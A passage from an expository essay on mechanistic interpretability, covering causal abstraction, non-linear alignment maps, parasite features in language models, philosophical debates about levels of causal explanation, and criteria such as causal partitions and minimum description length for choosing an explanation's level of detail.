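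A map like the one in the last step works much like a very large lookup table. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and about the activations after every swap.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that different inputs produce different activations in each layer. Suppose that an adder's hidden layer holds only x + y and z. The inputs (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 4) then produce identical activations. But if we swap in a new value of y + z, the last-two-together algorithm has to add it to 2 in the first case and to 1 in the second. No map, however complicated, can fit the algorithm to that layer, because the layer doesn't record whether x was 2 or 1. Freely chosen variables can use information that the network ignores, but only if the layer still contains it.

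### Which maps can researchers actually find?

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from a limited number of examples. Sutter, Minder and colleagues first tested this on the "same or different" task with a small three-layer network. They compared picking neurons, rotating the activations as in DAS, and transforming the activations with a reversible neural network, which is a non-linear map. With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs fits much worse in the third layer than in the first two, so a researcher using rotations would conclude that the variables are easier to find in the early layers. With the non-linear map, the algorithm fits almost perfectly in all three layers.

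The most complex maps also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of more than 80% on a network with random weights, which can't do the task. As training went on, simpler maps reached similar accuracy.

They also studied language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the names repeat in the same order (John, Mary, John, Mary) or the reverse (John, Mary, Mary, John). Only the larger models learned the task, but the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. In the largest model, a non-linear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect fit throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training.

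These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The untrained network hasn't learned the task, but the map learns it by being trained on the algorithm's answers. Swapping a prompt with itself still changes nothing, so the success must come from swaps between different prompts, where the map can move the activations to a point that produces the right name.

Some maps failed. A third algorithm for the "same or different" task copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small, since the network's activations do seem to encode the first object. In the language models, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with other names. Reversible networks did learn maps for most of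 the other algorithms, and those maps worked on test examples outside their training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard's claim that reversible networks couldn't learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees is therefore true of the copying algorithm but not of most others.

Researchers could avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, but they might then miss variables that a network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues (2024), that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position, so the same symbol has the same direction at several positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but such variables may exist.

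Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to weigh a better fit against added complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, and they never settled it.

### Linear maps can invent variables too

Even if we allow only linear maps, we can still find an algorithm that the network doesn't use, as we did when we redefined the made-up adder's variables. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in trained language models.

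They begin with an imaginary algorithm in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English behaves like this. We can add to such a model one neuron that is −1 for male subjects and +1 for female ones. Nothing uses this neuron, so the model's behavior is unchanged.

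Suppose the model also has a direction for number, whose value is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and that it chooses "are" when the value is above 0. We rotate the gender and number axes by 45°, so that one new coordinate is (gender + number)/√2, and swap this mixed coordinate between the two sentences.

| Run | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
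| "The woman" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man", mixed coordinate from "the woman" | 0 | +0.5 | are |
| "The woman", mixed coordinate from "the man" | 0 | −1.5 | is |

The two sentences differ only in gender, by 2. Along the mixed coordinate this is a difference of √2, and rotating back adds 1 to both gender and number. The swap therefore changes the verb, which makes it look as if gender controls number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a variable like this a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

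A rotation can't choose how strongly gender affects number, so it fails if the difference in gender is too small. An invertible linear map that also stretches the activations can choose any strength. For perpendicular directions, the strength has to meet two conditions:

```
strength × 2 × separation  >  largest value + threshold

strength × spread          <  margin
```

"Separation" is the smallest distance of any subject from the midpoint between the genders, and "spread" is how much subjects of the same gender differ along the gender direction. "Largest value" is the largest distance of any input from 0 along the number direction, "threshold" is where the verb changes, and "margin" is the smallest distance of any input from a threshold. The first condition ensures that a swap between genders pushes the activations past the threshold, and the second ensures that a swap within a gender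 doesn't. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists whenever some strength satisfies both conditions. Both are easy to satisfy when subjects of the same gender are close together and the two genders are far apart, whether or not the two directions are related.

They then looked for parasites in real models. Their maps rotate the activations and apply a linear map to only two of the coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, these maps made gender control the verb more effectively than rotations did. They also did better in Qwen2-1.5b, where the best layer scored 2.83, against 2.03 for rotations. The scale is logarithmic, so the swap multiplied the odds of the target verb form over the other form by about 17 with their maps and about 8 with rotations. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did just as well,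 scoring 2.53 against 2.46 for the maps. The researchers leave open whether rotations found parasites in that model.

The gender algorithm is easy to reject without looking inside the model, because an undisturbed model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Sutter, Yao and colleagues required swaps between two female subjects to change nothing, instead of requiring the plural verb that the algorithm predicts. Their proof has a similar gap, because it shows that swaps within a group don't change the network's answer, which agrees with the algorithm only if that answer already matched the algorithm's. The theorem is therefore most worrying for algorithms that give the correct answers on ordinary inputs.

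### A carry that adds seven

Their other main experiment uses such an algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A plausible algorithm has a variable for whether the last digits add up to more than 9, which requires carrying a 1. If we replace this variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find the variable with rotations, but they found it with the slightly more flexible maps.

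Sutter, Yao and colleagues give several reasons to think that it is a parasite. They moved the activations to points throughout the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the model's answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, the inputs and outputs were separated along the same direction. Removing the two learned coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't need the coordinates.

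The most telling test replaced the 10 with other numbers. The same method could make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2 or by any other amount up to 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% each time. An algorithm in which the carry adds 7 looks like this:

```
R = x + y − 7 × carry        output = R + 7 × carry
```

For 27 + 64, R is 84 and the output is 91. Swapping in "no carry" changes the output to 84. This algorithm is correct on every sum, as is the version that adds 10 instead of 7, and both pass their swap tests. Nobody would propose that the model adds 7 when it carries, so the high score for 10 is weak evidence that it adds 10. The model may still have a carry variable that it represents non-linearly.

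Makelov and colleagues (2024) had already described a special case, in which one direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another steers the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. They considered the resulting variables illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful variable can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. In the parasites that Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe, both directions may be active on ordinary inputs, so a search for directions that are inactive or have no effect on the output could miss them.

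### Does such a network run the algorithm?

Geiger, Harding and Icard, who responded to the theorem but not to the work on parasites, accept its consequence that a network runs an algorithm even if the re-carving is contrived. For them, explaining something causally means knowing what would change it. A suitable re-carving provides this knowledge because it guarantees that someone can change the algorithm's variables one at a time and get the predicted results. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any algorithm that solves its task. By this standard, the circuit that stores the final answer in D2 does run the original "same or different" algorithm.

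They argue that an algorithm does not necessarily explain a network that runs it. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she uses the two-equalities algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. The algorithm predicts this only if new objects affect the variable for "same" as familiar ones do. A contrived map gives no reason to expect that, as the failure on unfamiliar names showed.

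Others would limit the maps directly, for example to "natural" ones, or require independent evidence of what a network's states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that such limits need justification beyond control over the network's behavior, because contrived maps also provide that control.

Parasite features make their reply harder to apply. In a further experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "The movie was excellent and pleasant", and learned a map in which the topic (entertainment or food) controls whether the model calls the sentiment positive or negative. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives that were absent from its training, where it made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. So success on new words doesn't rule out a parasite. It also helps to test predictions about other interventions, such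 as whether the model gets worse when we remove the variable. (A later section considers prediction on new inputs as a reason for choosing a level of detail.)

### Detail and maps are separate choices

We can separate the effects of granularity and re-carving by counting how many of the toy adder's five groupings (all three numbers kept separate, the three ways of pairing two of them, and the whole sum) fit each of three hidden layers.

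| What the hidden layer holds | Groups of units only | Linear re-carving allowed | Any re-carving allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z, which the output adds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x + y and z, which the output adds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The answer, plus unused copies of x, y and z | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The five descriptions in the top row come from granularity alone, and each merges quantities that the output uses. A ban on re-carving would exclude none of them, so it can't help us choose. In the bottom row, four of the five descriptions depend on the map, which connects unused copies to the answer, so a limit on maps excludes those four.

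Changing the level of detail doesn't remove a parasite. The carry variable has only two values, so the only way to make it coarser is to drop it. The versions that add 7 and 10 divide the inputs in the same way and differ only in how the map connects them to the output.

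## Do coarse and fine explanations compete?

Even if we rule out every contrived map, the toy adder that keeps x, y and z in separate units has five exact descriptions. Some keep more detail than others, and some, such as those built on P = x + y and Q = y + z, group the same units differently. Philosophers have long argued, mostly about minds and brains, over whether explanations of one event at different levels of detail compete. The question is easier to settle for networks, because we can intervene on them and see what happens.

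### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known argument that coarse and fine explanations compete. Suppose you decide to raise your arm and it goes up. Events in your nerves and muscles form a complete physical cause of the movement. If that cause is enough, the decision adds nothing to it. The movement could have two sufficient causes, like a death from two simultaneous bullets, but it would be strange if every action worked that way. Kim concluded that the decision either is that physical cause under another description or doesn't cause the movement.

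The same reasoning applies to the adder. The values of h1, h2 and h3 completely determine the output, so P seems to contribute nothing more. We also cannot change P without changing h1 or h2.

This is a strong argument against anyone who treats P as an extra ingredient of the network, but P is only the sum of two activations. Kim himself allowed that a property defined by its causal role has the causal powers of whatever physical state fills that role. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, distinguishes separate causes from more and less precise descriptions of the same feature. A wet road and an angry driver can both contribute to a car crash, and either could occur without the other. "The car was going 50 miles per hour" and "the car was going over 30" both describe the car's speed, one more precisely than the other. P and the pair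 (h1, h2) are like the two descriptions of speed, so they aren't separate causes. P and Q don't fit either case neatly, because neither is a less precise version of the other, yet both depend on h2.

### Matching the cause to the effect

Stephen Yablo (1992) agreed that we have to choose, but he thought the less detailed cause often wins. His example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red, including a scarlet target. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, so both colors can be relevant, but Yablo held that only one of them is *the* cause. He chose red. The pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target, so "scarlet" includes unnecessary detail, while "colored" is too general because the pigeon ignores green. Yablo called a cause with the right amount of detail proportional to its effect, and he used the idea to defend decisions as causes. If you had made the same decision to raise your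 arm but your nerves had fired slightly differently, your arm would still have gone up.

In the adder that outputs only whether the total is odd or even, x + y corresponds to scarlet and its parity to red. Changing x + y from 5 to 7 has no effect on the output, so proportionality favors the parity. The parity explanation also gives us information that citing the sum doesn't, because if only the parity of x + y matters, then 5 and 7 have the same effect. But proportionality ranks two descriptions only if one is a less detailed version of the other, so we can't use it to choose between P and Q.

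### Levels that answer different questions

Other philosophers and scientists deny that coarse and fine explanations compete. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) used the example of a cash register. We can ask what it computes and why. It adds, because a fair bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. We can also ask which procedure it follows, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, and how toothed wheels or transistors perform that procedure. A full account of the wheels doesn't replace an account of why the machine adds.

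Descriptions of a single procedure can also differ in detail. Geiger and colleagues mention stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still, but all three descriptions can be true of the same program. P and Q are harder for Marr's approach to handle because both describe the procedure and neither is a more specific version of the other.

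Carl Craver (2007) treats levels as a relation between a mechanism and its working parts. When a mouse learns its way around a maze, its hippocampus forms a map of the place, cells in the hippocampus strengthen their connections, and receptors on those cells let calcium in. An explanation that cites the receptors doesn't compete with one that cites the hippocampus, because the receptors' activity is part of what the hippocampus does. It is less clear how far down an explanation should go, or what counts as a part. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that this approach relies on principles about causation, parts and explanatory level that have yet to be spelled out.

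James Woodward's version works best for P and Q. He is the leading defender of interventionism, which defines causes by what happens when someone changes them. For Woodward, to explain something is to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and different variables let us ask different questions. With P we can ask what the output would be if the first two numbers added up to 6, with Q we can ask what it would be if the last two added up to 10, and both answers can be true of the same network.

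### Several real patterns

Daniel Dennett (1991) defended a more permissive view in *Real Patterns*. He held that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even with some errors. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. A group of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell moves. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid much faster than someone who updates every cell, as long as nothing gets in a glider's way.

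Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. One may have a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a complicated rule with few. They will sometimes bet differently on the next item, but both can make money overall. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which pattern is the real one. So his patterns, unlike Marr's or Craver's levels, can make conflicting predictions in particular cases and still be equally real.

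### The interventionist's variables problem

Woodward adopted Yablo's proportionality to try to show that coarse explanations are sometimes better. Franklin-Hall argues that this fails because interventionists accept anything with at least two possible values as a variable.

Woodward's condition is, roughly, that each value of the cause should go with a different value of the effect. "Red or not red" satisfies it, since the pigeon pecks in one case and not in the other. But so does a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan", so the condition gives no reason to prefer red. For any event, we can construct a variable like this whose two values are exactly what happened and some equally specific alternative that would have prevented the event.

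Suppose we require the variable to cover every way the effect could occur or fail to occur. Red would then be a better explanation than "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out crimson and green, but a list of every possible cause would be better still. If the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum with electricity, then "red, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more than red does. Similarly, an ecologist might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. By this standard, "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake" would be a better explanation.

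Franklin-Hall then considers a requirement that counts against the long list, which is that the causal relationship be stable. A relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. The long list needs these conditions plus those for food, tickling and stimulation, so it is less stable. But we can write the conditions into the variable, as in "red with the light on and the nerves intact, or food with enough air to carry the smell", and so on. This variable matches the effect one to one, covers every case and depends on no background conditions, but citing it amounts to saying that the pigeon pecked because it was in one of the situations in which it pecks.

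The trivial model of the adder is an explanation of this kind. Its only variable, S = x + y + z, matches the output one to one, covers every input and depends on nothing else in the layer, so it ranks above P and Q under these requirements. If we drop them and only count the what-if questions an explanation answers, the full list of activations ranks highest. Franklin-Hall points out that an explanation that opens a black box always answers more of these questions than one that leaves it closed.

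She concludes that interventionists have to limit which variables they accept. They could require variables to stand for natural properties, but Woodward wanted to avoid that sort of metaphysical commitment. Or they could appeal to human interests, as John Campbell does when he prefers variables that we can currently manipulate. We can change someone's behavior more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which is a reason to explain the behavior psychologically. This preference doesn't help much with a neural network, because a researcher can set any activation directly.

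Franklin-Hall, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, proposes that a good explanation balances abstraction against stability, citing causes that are abstract but still do a lot to make the event stable. To apply this to networks, we would need a way to weigh added detail against added stability, and the next section covers measures that provide one.

### Why red may be detailed enough

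In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) thinks interventionists can cite red without specifying the shade. They hold that an explanation should identify changes that would have prevented the event. Anything we learn from "scarlet or cyan" we also learn from "red or not red", since turning the target cyan is one way of making it not red. From "red or not red" we also learn that a crimson target would have made no difference.

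The step from red to the long list is different because we lose some information as well as gaining some. If red explains the pecking, then changing the target's color alone would have prevented it. From the long list, we learn only that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked if the target hadn't been red *and* nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated it. As far as we can tell from the list, the pigeon might have pecked because someone tickled it. An interventionist can therefore prefer red to scarlet without having to prefer the long list to red.

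This reply also applies to the adder. Unlike the trivial model, the algorithm with P can represent a change to the first two numbers that leaves the third alone. But Blanchard defends moderate detail only for explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the causes is a perfectly good answer. An algorithm for a network usually covers every input in a task, so his defense applies more directly to explanations of what a network did on one prompt.

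Blanchard also reports that Woodward has revised proportionality in response to an objection by Shapiro and Sober (2012). Suppose Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. It seems wrong to call "Y is 6 because X is 3" a worse explanation than "Y is 6 because X is 3 or 22". Woodward therefore no longer requires different values of the cause to produce different effects. On the revised view, there is no deep reason to prefer either red or a variable that lists every shade over the other. By the same reasoning, x + y and its parity would be equally good variables for the adder that outputs odd or even.

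### A test for real disagreement

For networks we can ask a more precise question, which is whether two explanations ever make different predictions about the same intervention. Take two algorithms, H1 and H2, that are both exact abstractions of a network L. Each has its own translations of states (τ) and interventions (ω):

```
τ1( Run(L_i) ) = Run( H1_ω1(i) )
τ2( Run(L_i) ) = Run( H2_ω2(i) )
```

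Suppose that both alignments also turn the network's output into an answer in the same way, for example by reading any output of 0 or less as a yes. Then for every intervention i that both alignments can translate,

```
answer of H1 under ω1(i)  =  answer of L under i  =  answer of H2 under ω2(i)
```

Both algorithms have to give the network's answer, so their answers can't disagree. For the same reason, they have to agree on any intermediate variable that both read from the same activations in the same way. If one algorithm's answers are less detailed, such as "even" instead of 10, the two still have to agree once we drop the extra detail.

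Two people who accept different algorithms can therefore disagree about an output only if one of these conditions fails. For example, an algorithm may fit only approximately. Suppose one algorithm is wrong on 10% of a set of swaps and another is wrong on 30% of the same set. They disagree on at least 20% of the swaps, because the first is right on at least that many of the swaps the second gets wrong. They disagree on at most 40%, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. Dennett's two bettors are in this situation.

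Explanations can also disagree on inputs that nobody tested. If every tested number is between 1 and 10, the rules "P + c" and "P + c, but never more than 30" pass the same swaps. For 11, 12 and 13, the first rule gives 36 and the second gives 30.

People can also disagree about claims other than what the network does under an intervention, such as the claim that a variable is absent or that a description is the only correct one. In the dispute over networks that multiply permutations, the two accounts used compatible variables, but the claim that the weights contained no matrices conflicted with the other account and turned out to be too strong.

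### Applying the test to x + y and y + z

With the base (2, 3, 4) and the source (5, 1, 9), swapping P gives 10 and swapping Q gives 12. These results don't conflict, because swapping P copies h1 and h2 from the source, while swapping Q copies h2 and h3. To compare the algorithms directly, we need an intervention that can be translated under both alignments. Setting all three units works, since together they cover every group in both algorithms. A unit that we don't want to change can keep its base value.

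| Values of h1, h2, h3 | Units taken from the source | Algorithm with P and c | Algorithm with a and Q | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 4 | h1, h2 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 9 | h2, h3 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 12 |
| 5, 3, 9 | h1, h3 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 17 |

The algorithms agree for any values, because (h1 + h2) + h3 equals h1 + (h2 + h3). The separate claim that the network adds x and y before it adds z is false here, because no unit ever holds x + y. Someone who infers an order of addition from the successful swap of P assumes that no other grouping would have passed.

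After GPT-2 small was trained on sums of three numbers, X + Y fitted its middle layers better than Y + Z, but both fits were only approximate. The two algorithms can therefore make different predictions here, and the evidence can favor one of them. The search learned a separate subspace for each variable, so each score comes from its own set of swaps, and the gap between the scores doesn't measure how often the algorithms disagree. A direct comparison would require making a single change to the activations and working out what both algorithms predict.

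### When do two interpretations count as the same?

Two different algorithms can describe the same network without contradicting each other. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the algorithms with P and Q are not equivalent if variables can be matched only to groups of units. The adder with three separate units implements both, but a network that stores only x + y and z implements only the one with P.

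Nested descriptions aren't equivalent either. Every network that implements the algorithm with three separate numbers also implements the one with P, but some networks implement only the one with P. Coarser interpretations have more implementations, and the trivial model has the most. Sun and Toneva also prove a limit on how errors add up across levels. If an algorithm's output is within some distance of the network's, and a coarser algorithm's output is within the same distance of the first algorithm's, then the coarser algorithm's output is at most twice that distance from the network's.

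Their definition is useful only if the researcher fixes a level of detail and limits the alignments. They prove that without these restrictions, any two networks that give the same outputs count as equivalent. One part of the proof reduces both networks to the same trivial model. Another part builds a larger network that runs the two side by side and averages their answers, so that each original network is an abstraction of the larger one.

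This second construction covers only interventions on the input and the output. Suppose we average the outputs of an adder that stores x + y and one that stores y + z, give both the input (2, 3, 4), and change x + y from 5 to 6. The first adder now gives 10 and the second still gives 9, so the combined network gives 9.5, while the algorithm with P predicts 10. The combined network therefore fails the test for P when we compare final outputs, and it fails the test for Q in the same way.

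Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva use a score called congruity to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation, without interpreting either one. They make variants of each network by altering components that the task doesn't need, then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Activations are similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1, and if the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

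Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm. The average score among the sorting algorithms was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. A coarser description, "sort the list, then check it", would merge the four sorting algorithms into one, so whether they count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail.

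Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. A comparison of the two families on the task of choosing "Mary" over "John" gave average similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families were more alike than the rest, and the reason is unclear.

All these experiments compare different networks. The score can't be used to choose between two explanations of one network, because comparing the network with itself should give a score near 1 whichever algorithm we think it runs. The comparison's level of detail also depends on which components the researchers alter to make the variants. For the "John and Mary" task, they altered only the attention heads outside the known circuit, so the comparison is at the level of that circuit.

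## How do researchers justify the level of detail they choose?

If two accurate descriptions of a network don't contradict each other, researchers can't use accuracy to choose between them, so they give other reasons for their choice. They may take their variables from a theory of the task, or use a mathematical rule that picks out one level. They may also choose variables that help predict what the network will do on new inputs, or that suit how they plan to use the explanation.

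### Starting from a theory of the task

Many researchers take their variables from outside the network. The algorithm for the "same or different" task, for example, came from psychology, and Geiger and colleagues describe the dispute behind it. Humans and chimpanzees can judge whether two pairs show the same relation, although chimpanzees and small children need help from symbols, and pigeons have not managed it. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a symbolic system and that neural networks wouldn't generalize correctly. Later experiments showed that they can, and researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the psychologists' algorithm in one network. Because psychologists had already proposed the algorithm, the researchers could fit only the alignment to the network.

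A theory of the task also lets us say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network treats one pair of different faces as the same and therefore gives a wrong answer. We could write an algorithm whose variable for the second pair includes this exception. It would fit the network perfectly, but it would not let us call the answer a mistake. The original algorithm fits only approximately, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that it may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresents the two faces as the same.

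One task can have several theories. Researchers proposed four algorithms for checking a price against two bounds, and the task alone gave no reason to choose one over the others. The variables in a theory can also be wrong, as "black" and "white" were for the network that plays Othello. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, raise the same worry about neuroscience. In one of their examples, researchers recorded neurons in the human amygdala while patients looked at whole faces, partly hidden faces, or single regions such as the eyes, then sorted the neurons by whether they responded more to whole faces. If the neurons respond to something that the pictures don't isolate, this experiment won't reveal it.

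### The coarsest partition that keeps every difference in effect

Instead of guessing the variable, we can construct it from its effects. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, do this for images that influence some behavior T. Two images belong to the same group if showing either one makes the behavior equally likely:

```
i1 ~ i2    if    P( T | set the image to i1 ) = P( T | set the image to i2 )
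```

They call the resulting groups the causal partition. In their example, a hidden cause sometimes puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes the behavior more likely. Another hidden cause sometimes adds a horizontal bar, which itself influences the behavior. Both bars predict the behavior, but drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't affect it, so the causal partition has two groups, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

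The partition is unique because each image gives the behavior exactly one probability, and the partition groups images by that probability. Merging two groups would combine images with different effects, and splitting one would separate images with the same effect. The smallest finite-state machine for a language is unique for much the same reason, since it merges states that lead to the same outputs on every future input.

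Testing every image would take too long, but a theorem by Chalupka and colleagues reduces the number of tests needed. Researchers can first group the images by how well they predict the behavior when nobody intervenes. Except in cases that occur only by coincidence, the causal partition merges some of these groups and never splits one, so researchers need to test only one image from each group.

All of this assumes that we know which effect to look at. Chalupka and colleagues (2015) drop that assumption and construct the cause and the effect together. They simulated 100 neurons responding to images. Some of the neurons tend to fire in a single pulse when the image has a horizontal bar and in a 30 Hz rhythm when it has a vertical bar. The others produce a rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. From 10,000 images and the neurons' responses, the procedure recovered four causes (either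 bar, both or neither) and four effects (pulse, rhythm, both or neither). It left out the second group's rhythm, although that rhythm is a prominent pattern in the data.

A researcher can then make the effect coarser, and the way they do so determines how coarse the cause becomes. If we ask only whether there is a pulse, the cause is whether the image has a horizontal bar. If we ask only about the rhythm, the cause is whether the image has a vertical bar. Neither cause is a coarser version of the other, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either question.

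The level of detail for the adder with three hidden units depends on the choice of effect in the same way. Suppose x, y and z each range from 1 to 10, and we merge values of x + y that have the same effect for every value of z.

| What we count as the effect | Values of x + y that merge | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | None | 19 |
| Whether the sum is more than 15 | 2 to 5 merge, and so do 15 to 20 | 11 |
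| Whether the sum is odd or even | All odd values merge, and so do all even values | 2 |

The condition "for every value of z" matters here. Chalupka and colleagues' definition averages over any causes outside the image. If we averaged over z in the same way, the total would be odd half the time whatever x + y is, so all 19 values would merge and x + y would seem to have no effect on whether the total is odd.

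Chalupka and colleagues warn that the causal partition may be barely coarser than the original measurements. This is likely in a trained network, where almost any change to the activations changes the output probabilities a little, so in practice researchers have to decide how small a difference to ignore. Chalupka and colleagues also prove that almost no system has an exact description coarser than its causal partition. When one exists, as with the two bars, they take it as a sign of separate mechanisms.

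Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, use invented figures for smoking and age at death to argue that the partition can also merge the wrong things:

| Smoking habit | Dies before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brands | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| None | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

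The partition separates Marlboro smokers from other smokers because their probabilities differ by up to 0.004. It also merges dying before 50 with living to 90 because those two columns are identical. For most purposes, we would group the smokers together and keep the two lifespans separate.

### The shortest description

The minimum description length principle favors the explanation that lets us describe the data in the fewest bits, counting the explanation itself. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses it to choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The description is a message that lets someone who has the dictionary reconstruct a network's activations. For each token, it includes which features are active, their strengths and a correction for the remaining error. A bigger dictionary leaves a smaller error, but identifying one of 98,304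 features takes 16.6 bits, compared with 9.6 bits for one of 768. For images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used features for line segments rather than for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

We can apply the idea roughly to the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small. Suppose that k features are active per token, the dictionary has m entries, and each strength takes b bits. If the errors in the 768 dimensions are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the message length is, up to a constant,

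```
bits per token  =  k × (log2 m + b)  +  384 × log2(error)  +  (bits in the dictionary) / (number of tokens)
```

The table compares each dictionary with the smallest one, so a negative number means a shorter message. The last column assumes that each number in the dictionary takes 16 bits.

| Dictionary size | 8-bit strengths, many tokens | 16-bit strengths, many tokens | 8-bit strengths, one million tokens |
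|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,536 | +3 | +37 | +12 |
| 6,144 | −1 | +68 | +65 |
| 24,576 | −46 | +15 | +246 |
| 98,304 | −21 | +48 | +1,177 |

With 8-bit strengths and plenty of text, the dictionary with 24,576 features is the best of the five. If we record the strengths more precisely or have only a million tokens to describe, the smallest dictionary is best. So the principle does give an answer, but it depends on how precise the message has to be and how much data it covers, and the network doesn't determine either of these.

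Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, extend the principle from features to whole explanations. They first require each part of the explanation to match the network within a tolerance that the user sets. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the lowest total complexity, which combines the complexity of the wiring between the components, of the components themselves, and of relating the components to human concepts. Splitting a component into simpler ones reduces the complexity of the components but increases that of the wiring. The best level of detail is the point where further splitting no longer lowers the total.

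As a single component, the "same or different" task is a table with 16 rows, one for each combination of four binary inputs, so it takes 16 bits. The two-equalities algorithm needs a four-bit table for "same", which it uses three times, plus the wiring. If we list the two inputs of each step in order, the wiring takes 13.8 bits and the whole algorithm takes 17.8, which is longer than the single table. But "same" gives the same result when we exchange its inputs. A code that ignores their order needs only 9.8 bits for the wiring, so the algorithm takes 13.8 bits and is shorter than the table. With three shapes instead of two digits, the single table grows to 81 bits and the algorithm is shorter under either code.

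Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of relating components to human concepts depends on the reader's goals, background and abilities. Nobody has a good way to measure this cost, so they propose minimizing the other two and choosing a code that gives short descriptions to components we expect people to understand, such as sparse ones. They prove that if the code ranks explanations in the same order as people would rank them by difficulty, compression always improves the explanation. But choosing the code already requires a judgment about which components people understand.

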